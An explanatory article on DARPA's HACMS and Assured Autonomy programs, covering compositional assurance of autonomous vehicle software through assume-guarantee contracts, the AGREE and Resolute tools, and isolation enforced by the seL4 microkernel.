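# HACMS and Assured Autonomy: two DARPA tests of compositional assurance for autonomous vehicles

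## The idea of compositional assurance and the two programs that tested it

Compositional assurance justifies a claim about a whole system using claims about its parts and how they connect. For example, an engineer who wants to show that a drone obeys only its own operator would first establish properties of the radio software and the flight software, then show that these properties, together with the way the two are connected, rule out commands from anyone else.

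The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense, has run two programs that tested the idea on real vehicles. High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) ran from 2012 to 2017. Its researchers rebuilt the software of a quadcopter, a helicopter and some ground vehicles, and professional hackers then tried to break into it. Assured Autonomy, which DARPA announced in 2017, focused on vehicles in which part of the software learns its behavior from data.

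### Why work part by part

The main reason for compositional assurance is the cost of formal methods. These are mathematical techniques for specifying software and proving that it meets the specification, and the most demanding of them can prove that a program behaves correctly on every possible input. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system core with about 10,000 lines of C. Its developers spent about two person-years designing and writing it and eleven more proving it correct, and the proof is about 480,000 lines long.

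Vehicles carry much more code than that. *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* (Cofer, Gacek and colleagues, 2018) describes Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. Before HACMS, its mission computer, which talks to the ground station and runs the payload, had 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. The flight computer, which flies the aircraft, had another 20,000 lines of C. At seL4's rate of 48 lines of proof per line of code, the mission computer's own code would need over four million lines of proof, not counting Linux. seL4 needed an unusually large amount of proof, and other verified programs have needed less, but Fisher and colleagues still judged in 2017 that verifying all software to this standard was well beyond current capabilities. They recommend verifying only the code on which the security of the whole system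 depends.

This saves labor, but verifying the parts does not by itself verify the vehicle. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a retrospective case study, the quadcopter in HACMS started out with monolithic software, and an attacker who broke into one piece of it could get at all the others. A flawless autopilot is little use if a hacked camera driver can overwrite its memory. Assuring the whole vehicle therefore requires an argument that covers the connections between the parts as well as the parts themselves.

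### Contracts and the basic rule

A component is any part with identifiable inputs and outputs, such as a task in a program, a whole computer or a sensor. Its contract consists of an assumption about the inputs and a guarantee about the outputs that holds whenever the inputs meet the assumption. Assume-guarantee reasoning means proving a property of the system from its components' contracts, without looking inside the components.

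Take an invented drone with two components. The ground station requests an altitude x, in meters. The mission computer receives x and passes an altitude y to the flight computer, and the drone then flies at some altitude z. The contracts are:

- Mission computer (component 1): assumes nothing about x; guarantees 0 ≤ y ≤ 100.
- Flight computer (component 2): assumes 0 ≤ y ≤ 120; guarantees that z stays within 5 meters of y.
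- Whole drone: assumes nothing about x; guarantees z ≤ 105.

Write A₁ and G₁ for the assumption and guarantee of the mission computer, A₂ and G₂ for those of the flight computer, and A and G for those of the whole drone. The system contract follows if three implications hold:

- (a) A implies A₁.
- (b) A and G₁ together imply A₂.
- (c) A, G₁ and G₂ together imply G.

Here (a) is trivial, since the mission computer has no assumptions to satisfy. For (b), any number between 0 and 100 is also between 0 and 120. For (c), a drone within 5 meters of an altitude no higher than 100 meters is no higher than 105. We can therefore conclude, without reading either computer's code, that the drone never exceeds 105 meters, whatever the ground station requests.

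Now suppose that the mission computer let through any value up to 150. Step (b) would fail because at y = 130 the flight computer would receive an input that its contract does not cover. Cofer and colleagues automated this kind of check in a tool called AGREE, which tries to prove the system contract and, when it cannot, produces a scenario that violates it.

The rule can also be applied in layers. If the flight computer consists of a dozen tasks, the same three steps, with more terms, derive its contract from theirs. The contracts of tasks that are not divided further need another kind of support, and Cofer and colleagues mention model checking (an automatic search through a program's possible states) and testing. An engineer can replace one task with another that meets the same contract without changing the argument for the layers above. For a vehicle whose software changes every few months,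 this matters almost as much as the reduction in proof work.

The flight computer's contract in the example makes a guarantee about the altitude z, which the flight computer affects only indirectly. It sends commands to the motors, the motors move the airframe through the air, an altimeter measures the resulting altitude, and the flight computer acts on that measurement. Engineers call this combination of controller, vehicle and sensors, each acting on the next over time, a closed loop. The guarantee about z is a claim about the whole loop, so proving it requires a mathematical model of how the airframe moves, along with assumptions about wind and the altimeter's accuracy.

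Loops can also make the reasoning circular, because the altimeter's reading depends on what the controller did and the controller's action depends on the reading. This is usually solved by induction over time. Suppose the altimeter's guarantee at step t relies only on the controller's behavior up to step t − 1, while the controller's guarantee at step t relies on altimeter readings up to step t. At the first step the altimeter's guarantee relies on nothing, so it holds, and therefore the controller's does too. The controller's guarantee at the first step then supports the altimeter's at the second, and the same argument covers every later step. Without such a delay somewhere in the loop, both guarantees could fail together, because each is promised only if the other holds.

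Some claims, such as that an encryption scheme is strong enough, are hard to write as a relation between inputs and outputs. For these, engineers use an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets a stated claim. The argument is a tree, with the main claim at the top, narrower claims below it, and test reports, proofs or expert reviews at the ends. One example from Cofer and colleagues starts from the claim that an unmanned air vehicle (UAV) executes only unmodified commands from the ground station. This divides into a claim that the encryption algorithm is correct and a claim about the path of the data between the decryption component and the point where the vehicle carries out the command. A companion tool, Resolute, checks the second claim against a model of the system, but the first needs evidence from elsewhere.

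### Five premises

A proof from contracts is about a model of the vehicle, so applying its conclusion to the real vehicle requires further premises. The first four below follow the four elements of what Cofer and colleagues call architecture-driven assurance. The fifth makes explicit the conditions outside the software, which the contracts include only as assumptions.

1. The contracts together imply the system claim. In the drone example, steps (a) to (c) establish this.
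2. Each component meets its contract. The mission computer's code does cut every request down to 100 meters. Cofer and colleagues add that components must be free of vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit, and the reason is easy to see: an intruder who gets in through a memory error can replace the very code whose contract somebody proved.
3. The running system has only the interactions in the model. Tasks run when and where the model places them, and no data flows between components that the model leaves unconnected. If the camera software can write to the memory that holds y, the drone may climb to 500 meters while every proof about its two computers remains valid.
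4. The built image matches the model. The image is the file of machine code and settings that engineers load onto the computer. A configuration mistake that sends x straight to the flight computer defeats the argument even if the first three premises are true of the design.
5. The assumptions about the world hold. The wind stays within the modeled range, the altimeter works, the processor executes instructions as its manual describes, and the attacker has only the powers that the designers allowed for.

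DARPA was aware of the fifth premise from the start. The slides from its *High Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) Proposers' Day* (2012), a briefing for prospective bidders, make the proofs the agency wanted conditional on the software running on hardware that satisfies the hardware description and in an environment that satisfies the environment description.

The conclusion needs all five premises, so confidence in it cannot exceed confidence in the weakest of them, even with a proof of premise 1. The premises also need different kinds of evidence. A tool can prove premise 1. Premises 2 to 4 can be proved in principle, but the HACMS teams proved only some of what they needed and relied on testing or trust for the rest. Nobody can prove premise 5, but engineers can make the assumptions modest, measure whether they hold, or have the vehicle detect when they stop holding.

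### HACMS, 2012 to 2017

By 2012 researchers had shown that they could take over an ordinary car from a distance, through connections such as its Bluetooth link or built-in cell phone. Developers customarily patched each flaw after somebody found it, but DARPA wanted software built without such flaws. Its program manager, Kathleen Fisher, presented HACMS to prospective bidders on February 21, 2012, and two days later the agency posted its solicitation, *High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS)* (2012). The goal was technology for building "high-assurance" cyber-physical systems, meaning computers that control physical machinery, are functionally correct, and satisfy appropriate safety and security properties. SciTechDaily described developing techniques to make proofs composable as a key technical challenge of the program, and the slides from the February presentation listed, among the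 research problems, how to design components so that their combination has the desired properties.

The plan covered four and a half years in three 18-month phases. DARPA sought five kinds of contractor: military vehicle experts, formal-methods researchers for operating systems, formal-methods researchers for control systems, integrators to combine the pieces, and a red team of professional penetration testers to attack the results. DARPA spent about $23.9 million on HACMS in fiscal year 2014, planned $24.0 million for 2015 and asked for $34.5 million for 2016.

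Researchers worked on pairs of vehicles. They developed their tools on an open vehicle, available to everyone in the program, and specialists then applied the same tools to a restricted one. The air team's open vehicle was a hobbyist quadcopter that became the SMACCMCopter, and its restricted vehicle was the Unmanned Little Bird, which is 32 feet long and weighs 4,700 pounds. The team included the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the University of Minnesota, the software firm Galois, the Australian research group Data61 and Boeing. The program's other vehicles included an unmanned ground vehicle and an American-built car.

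In the first phase, the air team replaced most of the quadcopter's software, producing about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and put seL4 underneath the Little Bird helicopter's existing mission software. In the second, it gave the quadcopter a separate mission computer, to resemble the helicopter. It also included an unverified Linux application for the camera, since designers can seldom replace everything on a real vehicle. In the third, it extended its work to the Little Bird's flight computer. The red team attacked at the start and at the end of each phase. It broke into the original vehicles easily, but Cofer and colleagues report that it found no exploitable vulnerabilities in the re-engineered parts of either aircraft.

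The air team mostly set out to establish claims about who controls the vehicle. One of its requirements was that the UAV execute only well-formed commands from the ground station. Fisher and colleagues describe the program's assumed attacker as someone who has no physical access to the vehicle but knows everything about it, including its source code. They say the program emphasized remote attacks because one attacker could strike many vehicles at once over a wide area. Cofer and colleagues treat every command from an authorized user as legitimate, even one that would crash the aircraft, arguing that designers should not limit in advance what a military operator may choose to do.

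### Assured Autonomy, from 2017

HACMS aimed mainly at security against remote attack, while Assured Autonomy aimed at the safety of learned behavior, so the two programs tested different claims. A helicopter that flies into a hillside on its operator's orders may have fully met the HACMS requirement on commands. A neural network that fails to detect a parked truck can cause a crash without any attacker. The two aims overlapped somewhat, because late in HACMS the air team added geofencing, software that keeps an aircraft inside set boundaries whether an attack or an ordinary bug is pushing it out. But the red team's failure to break into the Little Bird is not evidence that anyone can assure the safety of a vehicle steered by a trained network.

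DARPA (2017) announced Assured Autonomy on August 16, 2017, with Sandeep Neema as program manager. He argued that existing safety standards were developed for systems with a human in the loop and assume that a system stops learning once it is in service. One alternative, popular for self-driving cars, was to drive the vehicle until its accident rate was comparable to that of human drivers. DARPA objected that this would take millions of physical trials, perhaps over decades, and that simulation gives very little confidence about rare, catastrophic events.

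The program studied learning-enabled components, such as neural networks, whose behavior comes from training on data. These components make premise 2 especially hard to satisfy. For example, a contract for software that finds obstacles in camera images would need to define an obstacle in terms of pixels, and nobody has such a definition. Premise 5 is also harder to satisfy, because the vehicle's operating conditions may drift away from its training data. The program therefore aimed for "continual assurance", which starts with a provisional argument at design time and keeps checking and updating it during operation (DARPA, *Assured Autonomy*, the program's official page).

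Military & Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA asks industry to improve machine autonomy for safety-critical aircraft applications* (2017) lists the solicitation's four technical areas: design for assurance, monitoring and control during operation, "dynamic assurance" to join the two, and integration on experimental vehicles. The plan called for an 18-month first phase and two 15-month phases, four years in all. The only available budget figure is for one participant, the research institute SRI, whose *ALES in Assured Autonomy* gives its share as $2.02 million.

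By January 2020 the first phase was over. DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) highlights three demonstrations, each pairing an organization that owned a vehicle with groups that built assurance tools. Boeing worked with the University of California, Berkeley, SGT Inc. and Collins Aerospace (the successor to Rockwell Collins) on a small aircraft taxiing across an airfield. The US Army's Ground Vehicle Systems Center worked with HRL Laboratories on a light off-road vehicle. Northrop Grumman worked with Vanderbilt University and the University of Pennsylvania on an undersea vehicle that inspects structures on the seafloor. Neema called the progress significant but said that important work remained before the technologies would be eligible for real-world deployment. For the second phase he planned to scale the tools up, cover more hazard scenarios and make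 the vehicles more robust to changes in their surroundings. By May 2022 the project had a different lead, William Martin, according to *Assured Autonomy* (2022), a listing by DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing.

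## Contracts on an architecture model

The first premise of a compositional argument is that the contracts together imply the system claim. A reader can check this on paper for a drone with two components. But Gacek, Backes and colleagues report in *Resolute* (2014) that the HACMS quadcopter's flight software had 35 threads (tasks that take turns on a processor) and that the description of its architecture ran to over 7,000 lines. Checking the premise at that size requires software that can reason about the description. The air team wrote the description in a language called AADL, and the team's tools AGREE and Resolute both work on it.

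### What an AADL model contains

The Architecture Analysis and Design Language (AADL) is a standard from the engineering body SAE for describing computers embedded in machines. A model lists the hardware (processors, buses, memory and devices), the software (processes, threads and subprograms) and the connections between the components' interfaces. Designers can attach properties, such as how often a thread runs, its deadline, its longest possible running time and the processor that runs it.

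The model contains at most a reference to each component's source file, not the code itself, and the tools treat the component as a black box. Rockwell Collins' *Secure Mathematically-Assured Composition of Control Models* (2017), the air team's final report, points out that the operating system does not appear as a component either. The model represents its work indirectly, through timing properties and connections. AGREE and Resolute assume premise 3, which the air team relied on the seL4 kernel to enforce.

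Some properties depend only on the structure of the model, such as whether a processor has enough time for all its threads. Others concern behavior over time, and the model needs contracts for these. AADL lets tool developers add their own notation to a model in blocks called annexes, and both AGREE contracts and Resolute rules are written in annexes. An engineer who reroutes a connection in the model therefore changes the input to both tools.

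### How AGREE proves a contract

AGREE, the Assume-Guarantee Reasoning Environment, treats time as a sequence of steps. Its contracts use past-time temporal logic, so they can refer to the present step and earlier ones. The operator *pre* gives a variable's value at the previous step, so the formula n ≤ pre(n) means that n never rises.

A component must meet its guarantee at a given step only if its assumption has held at every step so far. A single input that violates the assumption permanently releases the component from the contract, which is sensible because that input may have corrupted its memory.

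Backes, Cofer and colleagues (2015), in *Requirements Analysis of a Quad-Redundant Flight Control System*, set out the exact rules. Let A and G be the assumption and guarantee of the whole system, and A_c and G_c those of a subcomponent c. H(P) means that P has held at every step up to and including now. Z(P) is true at the first step, and after that it is true whenever P was true one step earlier. AGREE puts the subcomponents in a fixed order and then tries to prove two things:

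1. For each subcomponent c: H(A), together with H(G_v) for every v that comes before c in the order and Z(H(G_w)) for every subcomponent w, implies A_c.
2. H(A), together with H(G_c) for every subcomponent c, implies G.

The first rule covers steps (a) and (b) of the drone example, and the second covers step (c). Tahat (2025), in slides for Collins Aerospace, calls the first a check of component interfaces and the second a check of component implementations. An "implementation" in AADL is a set of subcomponents and their connections, and neither rule examines code. AGREE applies both rules at each layer of the architecture.

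The ordering rules out the circular reasoning that a loop without a delay would allow. Backes and colleagues imagine two components, each feeding its output to the other, that both assume their input is positive and guarantee their output is positive. Under rule 1, the component that comes first in the order can rely on the other's guarantee only up to the previous step. That doesn't prove anything about its current input, so the check fails.

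AGREE translates the model into Lustre, a language for programs that compute in steps. By default, each connection becomes an equation between the variables at its two ends. AGREE then passes the result to a model checker, usually JKind, which uses k-induction. To prove that a formula P always holds, JKind first checks that no run of the system violates P within its first k steps. It then checks that if P holds for any k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one. If both checks succeed, P holds for runs of any length. If the first check fails, JKind has found an actual run that violates P, and AGREE shows the engineer the value of every variable at each step. If only the second fails, the result is inconclusive, because the violation may begin from a state that the system can never reach. JKind can then try a larger k.

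The logical work inside these checks falls to a solver, a program that decides whether any values satisfy a set of constraints. People are bad at this even for small systems. Rockwell Collins' *Compositional Reasoning for Architectural Models* (2016), a set of slides, has an example with three components:

- A assumes that its input is below 20 and guarantees an output below twice the input.
- B assumes that its input is below 20 and guarantees an output below the input plus 15.
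- C adds its two inputs.
- The system assumes an input below 10 and should guarantee an output below 50.

Suppose A feeds both B and C, and B feeds C. The claim is true if the signals are whole numbers, because the input is at most 9, A's output at most 17, B's at most 31, and the sum at most 48. It is false if the signals can be fractions, since an input of 9.9 allows A to produce 19.7 and B to produce 34.6, for a sum of 54.3. A solver finds such a case at once, but a reviewer could easily miss it.

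### A worked example: only authenticated commands

A simplified drone with the same basic design as the HACMS quadcopter has a radio that passes incoming messages to a decryption component, which checks that each one came from the ground station. Accepted commands travel to the flight computer over a CAN bus, a type of shared wiring common in cars. The claim is that the flight computer executes only authenticated commands.

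At a given step, let d be the output of the decryption component, b what the bus delivers to the flight computer, and e the command the flight computer executes. Any of them may be empty. Let ok(m) mean that m came from a message whose authentication code matches the ground station's key. The following contracts are invented for this example.

| Component | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Radio | none | none |
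| Decryption | none | d is empty, or ok(d) |
| CAN bus | none | b is empty, or b = pre(d) |
| Flight computer | b is empty, or ok(b) | e is empty, or e = b |
| Whole drone | none | e is empty, or ok(e) |

The radio guarantees nothing because anyone can transmit on its frequency. Only the flight computer has an assumption, so rule 1 requires proving only that this assumption always holds. At the first step, no earlier d exists and the bus delivers nothing. At any later step, any command the bus delivers equals the previous step's d, which is ok by that step's decryption guarantee. The assumption therefore always holds. For rule 2, any command the flight computer executes equals b, which is ok, so the system guarantee follows.

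Now suppose that someone gives the camera software access to the bus, perhaps so that it can read the drone's position, and that this access also lets it write. The camera software runs on Linux and has its own WiFi link, so nobody can offer a guarantee about its output c. The best guarantee available for the bus becomes "b is empty, or b = pre(d), or b = pre(c)". The assumption of the flight computer no longer follows, and a model checker would produce a run like this one:

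| | Step 1 | Step 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decryption output d | empty | empty |
| Camera output c | "fly to waypoint 9", not ok | empty |
| Bus delivery b | empty | "fly to waypoint 9", not ok |
| Flight computer's assumption | holds | fails |

The engineer can remove the connection, make it read-only, or have the flight computer authenticate commands itself.

This works only if the new path is in the model. If a technician adds it only to the vehicle, the original proof still succeeds, but premise 3 no longer holds.

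The example's second gap is in the claim itself. An attacker could record a genuine "land now" message and retransmit it an hour later. Its authentication code would still match the key, so ok would be true and the drone would land. To prevent this, the ground station would have to number its messages, and the decryption contract would have to guarantee that each accepted number is higher than all earlier ones. Past-time logic can easily express this requirement, but AGREE cannot detect that it is missing.

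### How Resolute argues for the same claim

The air team used Resolute for its claim about commands. Users write rules that state what counts as sufficient support for a claim, and Resolute searches the AADL model for a way to satisfy them, without reasoning about runs of the system. If the search succeeds, its steps become an assurance case.

For the quadcopter, Gacek and colleagues used a pair of rules that refer to each other:

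- A component receives only messages that passed decryption if every connection into it carries either sensor data or only such messages.
- A connection carries only such messages if nothing can alter its contents and its source is either the decryption component or a component that itself receives only such messages.

Resolute follows the connections backward from the motor controller until each path ends at the decryption component or at sensor data. Gacek and colleagues also ran it on a version of the model in which a safety controller could bypass decryption and send messages directly to the vehicle. With the same claims and rules, Resolute marked the claim as failed and showed where in the model the failure was.

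The final model had seven times as many software components as the simplified one, but the team had to change very few rules. The main difficulty was that data flowed in loops, which the backward search could not handle. The team instead computed the set of all components that a message could reach before passing through decryption, then argued that this set was complete and that none of its components had access to the motors.

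Resolute can also use evidence that is not a proof. Under one of its example rules, the claim that other software cannot alter a process's memory counts as established if seL4 is listed in the model as that process's operating system. The evidence is a label in the model, which stands for a proof that other people did elsewhere. Under an alternative rule, the claim counts as established if every process that shares the same physical memory is memory-safe, meaning it never reads or writes outside the memory it is supposed to use. Rules can also call external programs, such as a scheduling analysis, which Resolute reruns each time it builds the case.

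With this flexibility, the argument is only as sound as its rules. Under the second decryption rule, a component that receives only decrypted messages counts as sending only decrypted messages. A component that received genuine commands but also made up some of its own would satisfy the rule. In the contract version, the bus's guarantee explicitly excludes this. Gacek and colleagues acknowledge that users can write any rule they like, so the case still needs expert review. Resolute improves on a traditional assurance case by keeping the argument consistent with the architecture.

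### Levels of control on the helicopter

In HACMS, the air team used AGREE mainly on Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird. The helicopter communicates with its ground stations through STANAG 4586, a NATO standard that lets any compliant station control any compliant unmanned aircraft. Because several stations may be in contact with one aircraft, the standard defines five levels of interoperability that determine what a station may do. According to a NATO implementation guide, they run from indirect receipt of data at level 1 to control of launch and recovery at level 5. A station needs level 3 to operate the camera and level 4 to steer the aircraft.

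The team modeled five of the components on the mission computer. One authenticates incoming messages, and another sends messages back to the ground. A third, the level component, records which station is in control and at what level, and forwards or ignores each message accordingly. A fourth interprets commands for the aircraft, and the last exchanges data with the flight computer. The level component's contract assumes that the fields of each control request are in their legal ranges, for example that the requested level is between 1 and 5. The authentication component guarantees this, so rule 1 could discharge the assumption.

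With these contracts, AGREE proved that a navigation command reaches the command interpreter only while the current level is at least 4. It also proved that at level 3 the aircraft acts on a request for control within 200 milliseconds, and that the aircraft starts in a mode called "no mode" and never returns to it after leaving. The team could not prove two other properties about mode changes because it lacked a complete description of how the command interpreter switches modes.

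Two other properties that the team had expected to hold produced counterexamples. One was that the aircraft enters its manual waypoint mode only when the current level is 4 or 5. AGREE found the following sequence:

1. At level 4, the level component forwards a message that asks for manual waypoint mode.
2. The command interpreter starts to process it.
3. Before it finishes, the station gives up control, and the level drops to 0.
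4. The interpreter finishes, and the aircraft enters manual waypoint mode at level 0.

The team concluded that the sequence was probably possible but harmless. The relevant level is the one at the time the message arrived, so the property may have been badly worded. The second counterexample was an artifact of the model, in which a later event overwrote a message carrying a route, whereas the real software keeps messages in a queue. Rockwell Collins says there was no good way to represent queues in AGREE.

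The proofs also relied on other simplifications. AGREE originally assumed that all components run in lockstep, but those on the helicopter do not, so the team added a separate clock for each component. AGREE did not use the scheduling information in the AADL model, so the team wrote the timing constraints by hand. These constraints assumed that threads never interrupt each other, which the team acknowledged was false. The team considered this harmless for the properties it was proving, since the threads run for a tiny fraction of the time between their starts. It argued that the properties should hold for the real software if the proofs still succeeded after each component's longest running time was raised to the total for all threads.

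Cofer and colleagues too generously describe this work as verifying the correct implementation of STANAG 4586 on the helicopter. Boeing had departed from the standard by letting any station with a sufficient level take control from another, and the team wrote its contract to match Boeing's rule. The contract also left out the list of stations that have permission to take control. AGREE established that the properties the team proved follow from Boeing's rules for levels, as the team wrote them down for five components. This is useful because a mistake in routing messages could give control of the aircraft to a station with authority only over its camera. However, the proof does not show whether the code follows the rules.

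### Proof times and errors on an airliner's controls

The clearest figures on AGREE's running time come from a related NASA project by the same group at Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota. Backes and colleagues applied the tool to a flight control system for a simulated airliner, in which four redundant computers check one another. They modeled five kinds of component with 32 guarantees in all, and the translation produced hundreds of variables per component. On a laptop, JKind proved the contract of the whole system from those of the four computers in 7 seconds. Proving the contract of one computer from its parts took 115 seconds, and that proof covered all four because their contracts were identical.

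These times suggest that computing power is not the obstacle for a model of this size. Backes and colleagues spent much of their effort turning English requirements into formulas, which exposed several errors. One requirement specified how to combine four sensor readings when their spread was less than or greater than a tolerance, but not when the two were equal.

A subtler error involved the gain, the factor by which a computer multiplies its command to an actuator to compensate for failed computers. One requirement set the gain to 0 when the system had declared the actuator command faulty. Another set it to 1 when the data link between the computers had failed. If both happened at once, no program could meet both requirements. The engineers who wrote the requirements and the researchers who formalized them had all missed this. AGREE found it with a realizability check, which tests whether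 a component could be built that meets the contract for every permitted input. Such checks matter for premise 1 because a contradictory guarantee implies every claim, including the system claim, which makes the argument worthless.

In a third case the design did not meet its requirement, and the domain experts decided that the requirement, not the design, was wrong. Backes and colleagues say that this happened often. The number of errors is therefore hard to interpret as a measure of safety, since many of the corrections changed a document but not the aircraft.

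### What the contracts leave open

AGREE assumes that the leaf contracts, those at the bottom of the hierarchy, hold. In the authenticated-command example, the cryptographic part of the argument depends entirely on the decryption component's guarantee, which neither rule checks. Support for that guarantee has to come from elsewhere, such as a separate model checker or test cases generated from the contract. The air team also wrote components in a language that rules out many common errors.

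Some requirements cannot be stated in a contract. NASA required the airliner to have a certain level of handling quality after two simultaneous failures, rated on a scale that depends on the pilot's judgment. Backes and colleagues replaced this with two precise properties: the average signal to each actuator stays within bounds, and the number of valid signals never rises. They considered both necessary for good handling, but an aircraft could satisfy both and still be hard to fly. In English, they described the second property as a decrease over time in the number of computers with a failed output component, which is nearly the opposite of the formula. The model checker used the formula, so a reader who relied on the English description would misunderstand what it proved.

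High-level requirements that mention details of low-level parts caused a different problem. To prove one, an engineer must expose those details in every contract in between, which defeats the purpose of hiding them. Backes and colleagues conclude that requirements need to be precise but abstract enough for compositional proof.

Past-time logic can express deadlines, because "no request has waited longer than 200 milliseconds" refers only to the past. It cannot express a promise that something will eventually happen, with no deadline, because no finite run can violate that promise. Fisher and colleagues report that the air team did prove a property of this kind for the quadcopter, that the motor controller eventually acts on every authenticated, well-formed message that reaches the vehicle.

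Contracts of this kind also don't include probabilities, so an engineer cannot use them to specify that a sensor fails less than once in a million hours. They also apply to one run of the system at a time, while secrecy depends on comparing runs. For example, a camera feed leaks nothing about an encryption key only if it would look the same with a different key. An engineer can sometimes make this comparison by putting two copies of the system in one model, but the proof becomes much larger.

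## Isolation enforced by a verified kernel

AGREE and Resolute assume premise 3, but it is false on most computers, because an intruder who takes over the operating system can read and change everything on the machine. Premise 3 holds only if something blocks undeclared interactions while the vehicle is running. To satisfy premise 4, engineers must turn the model into loadable software without adding interactions. On the mission computers of both its aircraft, the air team used the seL4 microkernel to block undeclared interactions and a chain of partly verified tools to build the software.

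### Capabilities

An operating system's kernel has full control of the processor and decides what all other software may do. Linux puts device drivers, file systems and network code in its kernel, so a flaw in any of them can expose the whole machine. A microkernel leaves these to ordinary programs. The seL4 microkernel manages only threads, memory, messages between programs, interrupts and access rights.

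The kernel represents the things it manages as kernel objects, including threads, pages of memory, and the endpoints through which threads exchange messages. A program can act on an object only if it holds a capability, which combines a reference to the object with a set of access rights. To stop another thread, for example, a program needs a capability to that thread's object. To send a message, it needs a capability with the send right to an endpoint, and the receiver needs one with the receive right to the same endpoint. Two programs share memory only if both hold capabilities to the same page, and one of them may be allowed to read the page but not write to it.

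The kernel stores all capabilities in its own protected memory, and a program refers to them by address. Murray, Matichuk and colleagues note in *seL4* (2013) that a program can make up an address but not a capability, and that the kernel rejects any address that doesn't lead to a capability.

Capabilities are the only source of authority in seL4, so a complete list of who holds which ones shows every way components could act on each other. That list is long. Heiser's slides *Making the (Software) TCB Trustworthy* (2019) count more than 50 capabilities for a trivial program in which one component sends messages to another. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2018) puts the number of kernel objects and capabilities on a system like the quadcopter's mission computer in the tens of thousands.

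### What the seL4 theorems mean

seL4's developers proved their theorems in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step of a proof. The oldest and most laborious of these theorems is functional correctness. It relates the kernel's C code to an abstract specification, a mathematical description of what each kernel call should do. Write run(C, s, a) for the set of states that the C code can reach from state s after a sequence of events a, and run(A, s, a) for the set that the specification allows. The theorem is that, for every s and a:

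run(C, s, a) ⊆ run(A, s, a)

The kernel's C code never does anything that its specification does not allow. For ARMv7 processors, a further proof extends this result to the machine code.

A kernel could satisfy this theorem and still be insecure, because the specification might allow something dangerous. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity* (2011), report that the specification once contained a few access-control violations, caused by rights that made little sense, such as read-only capabilities to threads. The developers removed those rights. They then proved three security theorems about the specification, and functional correctness carries these over to the code.

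The security theorems refer to a policy, a graph in which each node represents a component and all its kernel objects. Each arrow shows an authority that one component has over another, such as reading its memory or sending it messages. The policy is much smaller than the list of capabilities and resembles a box-and-arrow architecture diagram.

Authority confinement limits how the capabilities themselves can change. If the system's capabilities are within the policy before a kernel call, they are also within it afterward. By induction, a system that starts within the policy stays within it, so no component gains authority that the policy doesn't give it. The theorem applies only to policies that meet certain conditions. For instance, if one component can pass capabilities to another through an endpoint, the policy has to treat the two as a single component, since either could end up controlling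 the other.

Integrity means that whatever a component does, including any kernel call it makes, it can change only what the policy allows. If A's only authority over B is the right to send to an endpoint from which B receives, then A can affect nothing outside itself except B's thread state and message buffer. The theorem covers a single kernel call, but it extends to runs of any length because any two permissible changes made in succession add up to a permissible change.

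Confidentiality limits what a component can learn. The proof by Murray and colleagues compares two runs of a partitioned system, which the contracts in AGREE cannot do directly. A partition p, and every partition that the policy allows to inform p, start out identical in both runs, while the remaining partitions differ. The theorem guarantees that p's contents remain identical across the runs, so p learns nothing about partitions not allowed to inform it. This requires a stricter configuration than integrity does. Partitions take turns on a fixed schedule, only the timer may interrupt the processor, and devices may not write directly to memory. The theorem does not cover what p can infer from precise timing.

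The proof uncovered several ways for information to leak that even experienced seL4 developers had not considered. For example, seL4 destroys an object when the last capability to it is deleted, so a partition that deleted its own capability might be able to tell whether another partition still held one. The team prevented this by requiring an extra copy of every capability that crosses between partitions, stored where no partition can reach it, so that no partition can delete the last one.

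### A contract for unexamined software

Integrity gives engineers a contract for any component, even one whose code nobody has examined. The contract has no assumptions and guarantees that the component changes only what the policy permits. Sewell and colleagues point out that engineers can work this out from the policy alone. This is especially valuable for a component such as a Linux system, whose millions of lines of code are far too many to verify.

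This is the main reason isolation reduces the work of composition. Without it, an engineer would have to show that no component corrupts any other. In a system of ten components, each might corrupt any of the other nine, which makes 90 cases, and each case requires analyzing the code of the component that might cause the corruption. With seL4, one proof about the kernel covers all 90 cases, as well as those in any other system that meets the theorem's conditions. The engineer only has to check that the arrows in the policy are the intended ones. A new version of the camera software doesn't require a new proof, as long as it holds the same capabilities.

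Some components need too much authority for the theorem to constrain them. Sewell and colleagues discuss a device that connects one terminal to either of two networks and must prevent information from passing between the networks. For each new connection, a small manager program shuts down the old router, which is a large Linux system, and starts a fresh one with access to only one network. The manager has access to both, so integrity places few limits on what it might do. Engineers must verify the manager's code, apply the theorem to everything that runs between its actions, and combine the results into an argument about the whole run. They do not have to verify the router's code, which is much larger.

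### From the diagram to the running system

The theorems guarantee that components stay within a policy. They don't guarantee that the policy matches the AADL model. Somebody has to create the right capabilities when the computer starts, and one mistake among tens of thousands could open a channel that is missing from the model. The air team generated them automatically:

1. Trusted Build, the team's own tool, reads the AADL model and generates a system description for CAmkES, a component platform that runs on seL4. It also generates thread priorities, scheduling information and communication code.
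2. CAmkES translates each connection into kernel objects. In a remote procedure call, one component calls a function that belongs to another, and CAmkES implements this with an endpoint. It implements an event, which is a bare signal, with a notification object, and shared data with memory pages that both components can access.
3. CAmkES writes a list of every kernel object and capability that should exist at startup, in a language called capDL. It also writes "glue code", which packs a function call into a message and unpacks it on the other side.
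4. When the computer starts, a program called the initializer creates the objects and capabilities on the list.

Fernandez (2016), in *Formal Verification of a Component Platform*, explains how the translation from CAmkES to capDL could go wrong. For example, component *a* calls functions in *b* and sends events to *c*. Events carry information in one direction, so *c* should be unable to affect *a* or *b*. If the generator mistakenly gives *c* a capability to the endpoint between *a* and *b*, *c* can communicate with both. The error is visible in the capDL file, but the file is long and developers rarely read it. In a subtler version, the generator gives *c* access to a page of memory that contains *a*'s program code, and *c* can then rewrite *a*'s code while *a* is running.

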